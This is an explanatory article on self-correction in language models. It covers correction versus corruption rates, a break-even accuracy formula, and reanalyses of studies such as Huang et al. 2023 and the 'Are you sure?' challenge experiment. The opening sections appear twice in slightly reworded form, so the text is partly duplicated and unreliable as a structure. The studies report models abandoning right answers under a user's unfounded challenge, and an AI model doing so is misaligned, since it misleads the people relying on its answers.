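# Whether language models can correct wrong answers, their own or another model's, and how the evaluator's size matters

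## How the correction of wrong answers is tested and counted

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. People use such models to answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write code, and some of the answers are wrong. A common remedy is to give a model the question and the first answer, and ask it to check the answer and fix it if necessary. The checking model can be the one that wrote the answer or a different one, smaller or larger. Published experiments disagree on whether this helps. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed these experiments in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found that many had stated their research question vaguely or used a design that made correction look more effective than it was.

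### The experiment and its roles

The standard experiment starts with a set of questions whose right answers the experimenters know. One model, the generator, answers them. An evaluator then receives each question and the generator's answer, and returns a verdict, a comment or a new answer. The experimenters score every question by the same rule before and after the evaluator's turn. The rule can be that the answer matches the reference answer or, for code, that it passes a fixed set of tests.

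Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, argues for keeping each question's scores before and after correction, because the two totals show only the difference between answers gained and answers lost. For example, a published fall from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 for OpenAI's GPT-4 could include anywhere from zero to nine repaired answers.

"Evaluator" covers several roles. A verifier only judges whether an answer is correct, a critic writes comments for another step to use, and a refiner writes the revised answer. The literature uses these words loosely. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad in which a model writes a solution, a "verifier" writes a bug report on it, and the model uses the report to rewrite the solution. That "verifier" is a critic by the definitions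 above, though it also acts as a verifier at the end, when the system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five.

One model often plays every role, sometimes in a single reply. If it revises its own answer without outside information (no tool, hint or second model), the procedure is called intrinsic self-correction.

### Size and ability

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The name often includes this number, as in Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 72 billion parameters. A model family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer and one training recipe. The Qwen3 family, for example, ranges from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters.

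Size is a poor guide to ability across model families. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, tested models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Qwen2.5-7B answered 91.9% correctly, while Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, answered 50.1% correctly. A DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters scored 82.4%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, report that Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of a set of difficult mathematical problems, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%.

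Even the parameter count is ambiguous for some designs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used it as the evaluator for generators of 4 to 12 billion parameters. It differed from the generators in family, in total size and in being a reasoning model, one trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The researchers say they cannot tell which difference produced their results. A cleaner design varies size within one family and also measures ability directly. Zhou and colleagues measured ability by drawing 64 answers per question from every model, including the evaluators, and taking the share that was right.

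### Corrections, corruptions and the break-even point

Three numbers describe what happens to a set of answers. The starting accuracy *p* is the share that is right before the evaluator's turn. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision. The corruption rate *g* is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision. (Reitich writes γ for *g*.)

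A share 1 − *p* of the answers starts out wrong, and revision turns a fraction *c* of it right, which adds (1 − *p*)*c* to the accuracy. A share *p* starts out right and loses a fraction *g*, which subtracts *pg*. Hence

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pg*

This is bookkeeping and holds exactly for any set of paired scores. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even condition:

*c* = *g* · *p* / (1 − *p*)

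Correction raises accuracy only if *c* is above that value. Liu and Meng independently reached the same threshold in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026) and stated it as a rule to keep revising only while *c*/*g* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose an evaluator repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, which sounds like a good bargain. Out of 100 answers, the expected results are these:

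| Right at the start | Repaired (*c* = 40%) | Spoiled (*g* = 10%) | Change | *c* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 6 | +10 | 15% |
| 75 | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 | 30% |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 40% |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | −5 | 90% |
| 95 | 2 | 9.5 | −7.5 | 190% (impossible) |

The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. Reitich points out that at 95%, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above one in nineteen, since *c* cannot exceed 100%. This makes good generators hard to improve even if their errors are no harder to see.

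Solving the condition for *p* shows that correction raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *g*). *AMTFV* (2026), which presents a tool-assisted method for checking mathematical answers, reports a correction rate of 18.4% and a corruption rate of 2.8%, against 9.4% and 3.7% for an earlier method called ProgCo. These rates give limits of about 87% for the tool-assisted method and 72% for ProgCo. I would not apply these limits to another set of questions, because the rates vary with the questions.

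## How the correction of wrong answers is tested and counted

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that replies to text with text. People use these models to answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write code, but some of the answers are wrong. A common remedy is to give a model the question and the first answer, and ask it to check the answer and fix any mistakes. The checking model can be the one that wrote the answer or a different one, smaller or larger. Published experiments disagree on whether this helps. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), surveyed these experiments and found that many stated their research question vaguely or used a design that made correction look more effective than it was, so it matters what each experiment counts.

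### The experiment and its roles

The standard experiment starts with a set of questions whose right answers the experimenters know. One model, the generator, answers them. An evaluator then receives each question with the generator's answer and returns a verdict, a comment or a new answer. The experimenters score the answer to every question before and after the evaluator's turn, using the same rule. The rule can be that the answer must match the reference answer or, for code, that it must pass a fixed set of tests.

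Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, argues for keeping each question's scores from before and after correction, because the two totals give only the difference between the number of wrong answers made right and the number of right answers made wrong. In one published result, OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200, but it could have corrected anywhere from none to all of its nine original wrong answers.

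"Evaluator" is an umbrella term for verifiers, critics and refiners. A verifier only judges whether an answer is correct, a critic writes comments for another step to use, and a refiner writes the revised answer. Papers don't always use these terms consistently. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad in which a model writes a solution, a "verifier" writes a bug report on it, and the model uses the report to rewrite the solution. By these definitions that "verifier" is a critic, though it also acts as a verifier at the end, when the system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five.

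One model often plays every role, sometimes in a single reply. If it revises its own answer without outside information, such as from a tool, a hint or a second model, this is called intrinsic self-correction.

### Size and ability

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The size is often part of the model's name, as in Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 72 billion parameters. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, such as Qwen3, whose models range from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters.

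Size is a poor guide to ability when models come from different families. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, tested models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Qwen2.5-7B got 91.9% right, while Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, got 50.1% and a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters got 82.4%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, report that Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of a set of difficult problems, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice as large, solved about 40%.

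Even the parameter count is ambiguous for some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used it as the evaluator for generators with 4 to 12 billion parameters. It differed from the generators in family, in total size and in its training as a reasoning model, one that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The researchers say they cannot tell which difference matters. A cleaner experiment varies size within one family and measures ability separately. Zhou and colleagues measured ability by drawing 64 answers per question from every model, including the evaluators, and calculating the share that was right.

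### Corrections, corruptions and the break-even point

Three numbers describe what happens to a set of answers. The starting accuracy *p* is the share that is right before the evaluator's turn. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision. The corruption rate *g* is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision. (Reitich writes γ for *g*.)

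A share 1 − *p* of the answers starts out wrong, and revision turns a fraction *c* of it right, which adds (1 − *p*)*c* to the accuracy. A share *p* starts out right and loses a fraction *g*, which subtracts *pg*. Hence

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pg*

This is bookkeeping and holds exactly for any set of paired scores. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even condition:

*c* = *g* · *p* / (1 − *p*)

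Correction raises accuracy only if *c* is above that value. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), independently reached the same threshold and stated it as a rule that revision should continue only while *c*/*g* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose an evaluator repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, which sounds like a good bargain. Out of 100 answers, the expected results are these:

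| Right at the start | Repaired (*c* = 40%) | Spoiled (*g* = 10%) | Change | *c* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 6 | +10 | 15% |
| 75 | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 | 30% |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 40% |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | −5 | 90% |
| 95 | 2 | 9.5 | −7.5 | 190% (impossible) |

The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. Reitich points out that at 95%, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above one in nineteen, since *c* cannot exceed 100%. This makes good generators hard to improve even if their errors are no harder to detect.

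Solving the condition for *p* shows that correction does not lower accuracy if the starting accuracy is at most *c*/(*c* + *g*). *AMTFV* (2026), which presents a tool-assisted method for checking mathematical answers, reports a correction rate of 18.4% and a corruption rate of 2.8%, against 9.4% and 3.7% for ProgCo, a rival method. The limit is therefore about 87% for the paper's method and 72% for ProgCo.

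*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use these denominators. It reports both corrected and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. On SAT, a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, none of the five models spoiled its answers to more than 2.1% of all questions. Mistral Large had that highest share, but it had only 34.6% right to begin with, so its corruption rate was about 6%. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy barely changed, from 35.0% to 34.5%, but converting the paper's shares gives a correction rate of 20% and a corruption rate of 38%.

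A model's rates also change with the instruction, the other material in the prompt, and the mix of questions. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B three different instructions for revising its GSM8K answers, 71% of which were right at the start. Asking the question again produced *c* = 44.9% and *g* = 8.3%, a gain of seven points. An instruction to look for errors raised *c* slightly, to 47.9%, and *g* to 22.3%, which by the identity above is a loss of about two points. Stressing confidence lowered both rates and left a gain of about five points. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When a helper text from a Mistral model was added to the prompt, it broke 100. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, rates pooled over all difficulty levels predicted accuracy to within a point on the original mix of questions, but were off by seven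 points on average when the test contained a single level.

Some systems revise their answers repeatedly. If both rates stayed constant, accuracy would approach *c*/(*c* + *g*) from any starting point, which is 80% in the worked example. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this accounting to many rounds. The measured result also depends on when the answers are scored. In *BiVerify* (2026), another method for mathematics, 27 of the 288 wrong answers that were corrected at some point were wrong again by the end.

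### Rejecting and repairing

To correct a wrong answer, an evaluator has to reject it and then replace it with a right one. The correction rate is therefore the share of wrong answers it rejects times the share of those it repairs. A rate of 40% could mean that it rejects 50% and repairs 80% of those, or the reverse. Likewise, the corruption rate is the share of right answers it rejects times the share of those it replaces with wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer does no damage if the replacement gives the same answer.

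False acceptance means judging a wrong answer to be correct, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, calculates the rate this way. An experiment with a pure verifier can measure false acceptance and how often the verifier rejects right answers. It can't measure *c* or *g*, because the score before the step is for the answer and the score after it is for the verdict, so Reitich keeps such experiments separate.

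In practice, a model can be better at finding mistakes than at correcting them, or the reverse. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) trained models to write plans and flag their own wrong steps. The best version flagged 99.2% of the wrong steps, and 90.5% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but this did not lead to effective correction. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that the main bottleneck was finding the mistake.

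The split assumes that the evaluator inspects the answer before it writes another. It may instead solve the problem again, silently or in its written reasoning, and compare the results. It then rejects the answer because its new solution differs, so the two factors no longer measure separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often do this. In 39.1% of the cases they analysed where a verifier rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution. Yang and colleagues' default instruction only repeats the question, so it has no separate step for rejecting an answer.

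How much of a problem a model must solve again to check an answer depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, where checking a filled grid takes far less work than filling it, with matrix multiplication, where there is no such shortcut for checking the product.

### What the evaluator scores on a fresh attempt

Solving again also creates a problem for experiments with two models, because an evaluator can score well without checking the generator's answers. Suppose the generator gets 60 questions out of 100 right and the evaluator would get 90 right by itself. If the evaluator ignores the generator's answers and writes its own, accuracy rises by 30 points. If the two models' errors are independent, the correction rate is 90% and the corruption rate is 10%.

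A fair test therefore needs a fresh-solution control, in which the evaluator answers the same questions without seeing the first answers. Correction adds something beyond solving the questions afresh if it achieves a higher score than the control, or the same score with less compute. Reitich's experiment, in which Mistral and Llama exchange worked solutions, includes this control because each model's unaided score is its baseline.

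Agrawal and colleagues had generator models produce four answers per question, and gpt-oss-120b then checked the candidates wherever they disagreed. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three mathematical benchmarks, correcting 148 wrong answers and making only 4 right answers wrong. When the generators checked their own candidates under the same instructions, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. This is good evidence that it matters which model does the checking. However, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not test whether gpt-oss-120b would have done even better by answering the questions directly. Half of the questions would have been unsuitable for that test anyway, because they were altered problems that the researchers had kept only if gpt-oss-120b solved them.

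A model that revises its own work should be compared with other uses of the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote over several fresh answers. Kamoi and colleagues ask for this comparison whenever a paper claims that correction beats other methods. They also object to careless instructions for the first answer, which leave easy mistakes for the revision to fix, and to any use of the true answers during revision. One method they examined revised only the wrong answers, so *g* had to be zero.

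### Injected and natural errors

A wrong answer can contain a natural error, which a model made by itself, or an injected error, which the experimenters placed in the text, for example by changing a number in a correct solution. Injecting an error lets the experimenters know where it is and show the same one to every model.

The results depend on how the experimenters introduce the errors. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) altered values at different places in a model's reasoning. The paper predicts that models will recover most often from copying errors, because a miscopied number contradicts the question, which the model can still read. It predicts that they will recover least often from errors carried through several later steps, because the rest of the text agrees with the error.

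Natural errors also differ from injected ones because they occur on questions that the generator got wrong. A model revising its own natural error may lack the knowledge needed to notice the error, while a model shown an altered number in a problem it can solve has that knowledge. Correction rates on injected errors are therefore likely to overstate how well a model can correct its own errors, and the size of the gap needs to be measured.

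Natural errors take more work to collect, because somebody has to find them. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step of three models' solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and each model then judged its own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had solved correctly. This result is modest, because a model that approved every step would score exactly its share of correct steps. It shows some skill at spotting errors but does not give the false acceptance rate.

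Agrawal and colleagues obtained natural errors with a known cause by changing one condition in a problem so that the obvious method for the original led to a particular wrong answer. The generators then made the mistake on their own. In one altered problem, someone is paid for mowing a lawn only after the first four times. When the generator checked its own candidates, it copied out that condition word for word and then approved a solution that counted payment for every mowing. In 83% of 41 such self-checks, the model discussed the changed condition and still passed the solution that misused it.

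## GPT-4 reviewing its own answers, and the same test on later models

Several papers from 2023 reported that language models got more answers right after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same question sets in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that the models got fewer answers right. Experiments published in 2026 still copy their design.

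### The experiment of 2023

Huang and colleagues used three question sets. GSM8K has school-level word problems, CommonSenseQA has five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 70B each answered 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 also answered 100 from HotpotQA.

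Each review took two more calls to the model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the first two sets, the first instruction was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the second asked for a better answer based on those problems. The researchers ran up to two reviews per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two | Reviewing wrong answers only |
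|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
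| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

In all ten rows, the score is lower after two reviews than before them. The last column shows why earlier papers reported gains. Two of them compared each answer with the true one and asked for a revision only if it was wrong, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This method requires already having the true answers, which makes the model's answers unnecessary. With it, GPT-4 rose from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K.

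On multiple-choice questions, the rule also reveals a lot of information. A model guessing at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its wrong CommonSenseQA answers in two attempts (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3), compared with 57% for GPT-3.5.

After one review that didn't use the true answers, GPT-4's number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich found that GPT-4 could have corrected anywhere from 0 to 9 answers in this review, so it must have made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong, a corruption rate between 4% and 9%. In the run that used the true answers, GPT-4 gained four right answers, all of which must be corrections. If it also corrected four in the run without them, it made twelve right answers wrong.

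The strength of the evidence depends on how many answers GPT-4 corrected and how many it spoiled, and neither number is known. If it corrected none and spoiled eight, chance would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time. If it corrected nine and spoiled 17, chance would do so about 17% of the time. The GSM8K result for GPT-4 is therefore less convincing by itself than the agreement among the ten rows.

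Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, later gave the same instructions to GPT-4-Turbo on 200 GSM8K questions. The model corrected 4 of its 11 wrong answers and changed 14 of its 189 right answers to wrong ones.

### Did the instructions cause the failure?

In their reply to the 2023 experiment, Liu and colleagues blame two of its choices. One is the wording of the instruction. Telling a model to "find problems" implies that there are some, so a model that follows the instruction will change correct answers. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is in a field. When asked to find problems, it changes its answer to "tropical forest" on the grounds that snakes also live in forests.

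The other choice is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Huang and colleagues had used a temperature of 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The reply compares three instructions at temperature zero: the original, one that asks whether the answer is correct, and one that asks the model to "verify whether the response above provides the most appropriate answer". With the last, which Liu and colleagues consider neutral, all four models' average scores over six question sets rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points. With the original, GPT-4-Turbo lost 8.6 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.7, although Mistral 7B gained slightly.

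The counts of changed answers show where the improvement came from:

| Model and questions | Instruction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | Find problems | 32 of 294 | 149 of 927 |
| | Is it correct? | 16 of 294 | 57 of 927 |
| | Neutral | 12 of 294 | 11 of 927 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | Find problems | 4 of 11 | 14 of 189 |
| | Is it correct? | 5 of 11 | 10 of 189 |
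| | Neutral | 3 of 11 | 2 of 189 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Find problems | 51 of 702 | 47 of 617 |
| | Is it correct? | 29 of 702 | 20 of 617 |
| | Neutral | 26 of 702 | 11 of 617 |

The neutral wording mostly led the models to keep their answers. GPT-3.5 changed only 40 of its 1,221 CommonSenseQA answers and corrected 4% of the wrong ones, for a net gain of one question. Liu and colleagues are right that wording caused most of the loss in accuracy, but that gain is weak evidence for the claim in their title.

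Some of their gains are larger. GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 47% on 100 HotpotQA questions, though the paper doesn't report how many answers changed. GPT-4-Turbo rose from 81% to 84.5% on 200 CommonSenseQA questions. However, its first answers to those questions scored between 84.5% and 86.5% at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.2, so the review only brought an unusually poor first attempt up to the normal level. On the full question set, it gained half a percentage point.

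Temperature affected accuracy less than the wording of the review instruction did. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its CommonSenseQA answers under the neutral instruction, its accuracy changed by +0.1 points at temperature 0 and −1.9 at temperature 1. Under the original instruction, the changes were −7.6 and −8.8. Neither factor explains the drop from 75.8% to 38.1% that Huang and colleagues saw, because accuracy fell only to 67.1% in the rerun with the same wording and temperature. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

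Huang and colleagues also tried milder instructions, at temperature zero. With "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo had one fewer right answer out of 200 on each question set after two reviews. So the two papers nearly agree about this model, since in both a neutral review changed its score by about one question in 200, up or down. Llama-2's score on GSM8K still fell from 62% to 41.5% with that wording, so a milder instruction does not prevent large drops in every model.

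The effect of a review also depends on the instruction for the first answer. Another 2023 paper asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words and then to add any it had missed. Huang and colleagues reran this with GPT-3.5, and the review raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. The first instruction had not made clear that the model should use every word. When they added that requirement, the first attempt used 81.8% of the words, and a review lowered the share to 75.1%.

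A result in the reply fits this pattern. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without writing out its reasoning. A review that made it reason first brought the score to 75.92%, the same as when it reasoned in its first answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. On average over three question sets, the neutral review added 0.6 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 4.3 for the one with 7 billion and 11.7 for the one with 14 billion. They tentatively conclude that larger models are better at correcting themselves.

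The starting scores make this doubtful. On GSM8K, the 14B model began at 74.5% and the 7B model at 83.6%, both below the 3B model's 85.2%. The first answers probably had a problem, such as wrong formatting or being cut off by a length limit, and the review gave the models a second chance to produce a usable answer. After the review, the 14B model was no better than the 7B model.

### "Are you sure?"

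*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a user simply questions a model's answer, in what it calls the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and reading legal contracts, and a simulated user then challenged each answer. The researchers left out any task on which a model had scored less than five points above chance. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy on average.

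The wording again made a large difference. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered the score by 8.1 points, even though it gave the model no outside information. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9 points, and a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by 22.8. These last two challenges go beyond intrinsic self-correction because they give the model outside information, which was false for most answers.

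Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its answers were right to begin with, so changing right answers could lower its accuracy by about 9 points, while changing wrong ones could raise it by at most 3.5. GPT-4 would therefore have lost accuracy even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, and it lost 6.4 points. Claude 1.3 distinguished less well between right and wrong answers. It changed 71.4% of its wrong answers and 59.9% of its right ones, and lost 35.1 points.

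Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on artificial conversations of this kind, which cut its loss of accuracy by 60%.

### Later models on textbook problems

The 2023 review procedure still lowers the accuracy of some newer models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,340 problems from college materials science textbooks for *MatSciBench*. They had five non-reasoning models review their answers to the 1,025 problems without images, using the same three steps as Huang and colleagues.

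Four of the models were less accurate with review than without it. DeepSeek-V3 dropped the most, from 67.0% to 62.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 each lost between one and two points. Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.3 points.

In the review runs, the models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. The published accuracies imply that about 67% of the answers were right at the start, so the models corrected about 14% of their wrong answers and corrupted about 10% of their right ones. At that starting accuracy and corruption rate, they needed to correct about 20% of their wrong answers to break even.

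In 69.6% of the cases where a review made a correct answer wrong, the model had criticised a mistake that was not there. Another 8.7% came from needless changes to rounding or precision. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, the models repeated 56.1% and replaced 28.1% with a different wrong answer.

The net loss was 2.6 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues say the loss was larger on easy problems because there were more right answers to spoil.

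### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks where review should work, and found consistent gains on SAT, the puzzle about satisfying a logical formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 97% and corrected all its remaining errors. The five models' correction rates ranged from 50% to 100%, far above those on the textbook problems.

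A model can easily check a proposed SAT solution by substituting the values and seeing whether each part of the formula holds. False criticisms are also easier to avoid, because each part clearly holds or fails.

To see whether this explains the gains elsewhere, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily answers can be checked in each subtask of BBEH, the hard reasoning benchmark. Subtasks with easier checking tended to have larger average gains from review (a rank correlation of 0.65). Those rated low on both checking and reasoning, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss. This supports the explanation, although the ratings are only models' estimates.

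Gemini 3 Pro Preview also improved on BBEH's multiple-choice questions, from 84.0% to 85.1%. It corrected 25% of its wrong answers and changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The gain is too small to be statistically significant, but it shows that a strong model can review its work on hard questions without the drop in accuracy seen in 2023.

Gains on very hard questions need to be interpreted more cautiously. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. It started with so few right answers that almost any reshuffling of its answers could raise its score.

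When models review their work, they can also replace good answers needlessly. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested thirteen more recent models on a harder kind of judgement. Engineers use simulators to predict which design for a computer system will run fastest, but a simulator always leaves some details out. The researchers altered one calculation in a simulator of systems that run language models, then built 29 pairs of problems. In one problem of each pair, the altered simulator still recommended the best of four designs, and in the other it recommended the wrong one. A language model that always followed the recommendation would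 score 50%.

Each model chose a design and was then asked to review its choice and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered. It received no new evidence, but it could open files it had skipped. With three repetitions, each model made 174 choices. The table covers the OpenAI models and includes the share of conversations in which each model had read the altered code.

| Model | Right at first | Corrected | New errors | Right after review | Read code before review | Read code by the end |
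|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 21 | 2 | 114 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99 | 8 | 3 | 104 | 27% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 | 4% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 | 13% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 | 16 | 1 | 102 | 2% | 72% |

All seven gained, as did five of the six Grok and Gemini models. The sixth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, lost one answer. Across the thirteen models, review corrected 179 choices and introduced 50 new errors.

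GPT-5.6 Sol made the most corrections, 31, but it had almost never looked at the altered code before its first choice. Many of these corrections may come from reading the evidence for the first time, after the review request had pointed it towards the simulator's flaws. The earlier experiments had the same problem when the first instruction was poor. GPT-5.6 Terra was in a similar position, and it changed almost as many right choices to wrong ones as it corrected.

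The results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are better evidence of self-correction, because both models had read the altered code in every conversation before making their first choice. GPT-6 Astra then corrected 14 of its 21 wrong choices and changed one of its 153 right choices to a wrong one. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 14 of 37 wrong choices and changed one of 137 right ones to a wrong one. These rates are much better than GPT-4-Turbo's on school arithmetic.

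In nearly all of these corrections, the two models had found the flaw but wrongly rejected a recommendation that was still sound, then returned to it on review. The request to name flaws probably did not cause these corrections, because it was more likely to make a model distrust the simulator.

Finding the flaw was often not enough to reach the right answer. In two runs of the same problem, GPT-5.6 Terra noticed that the simulator rounded down how much earlier work a design could reuse. In one run, it weighed this against the advantage of spreading the load evenly and kept the right design. In the other, it cited the rounding and switched designs without estimating how much the rounding mattered.

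Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the review with an independent second attempt or with another use of the same amount of extra computation. The 174 choices also cover only 58 problems, all about one kind of system. The experiment shows that the strongest models can improve their choices when asked to reconsider, but not that reviewing is the best use of the extra computation.

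### Repeated reviews

If one review helps or harms, several might do more of the same. With constant rates *c* and *g*, accuracy approaches the limit *c*/(*c* + *g*), as noted earlier. The speed depends on the rates too, because each review turns an accuracy of *p* into

*c* + (1 − *c* − *g*)*p*

and so multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − *c* − *g*. This is a two-state Markov model, in which the result of a review depends only on whether the current answer is right or wrong. Reitich notes that Liu and Meng, who are not the team behind the 2024 reply, describe repeated self-revision with a model of this kind.

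The model can be fitted to the 2023 results. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell 4 points in the first review and 2.5 in the second, so each loss would be 0.625 times the one before, and accuracy would level off at about 85%. The implied rates are 32% for correcting wrong answers (*c*) and 5.7% for corrupting right ones (*g*). That means about 3 corrections and 11 corruptions in the first review, and these counts are within Reitich's bounds. For Llama-2, accuracy would level off at about 32%, about half of where it started.

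Two changes in accuracy are just enough to calculate the two rates, so these fits don't test the assumption that the rates are constant. GPT-4-Turbo's results on GSM8K contradict that assumption. Its accuracy fell by 3.5 points and then rose by 2, which constant rates could produce only with a correction rate above 100%. The rise is only four questions, so it could be chance.

The rates are also likely to change after the first review, because it removes the mistakes that a model detects easily and leaves those it tends to repeat. The models in *MatSciBench* repeated more than half of their mistakes.

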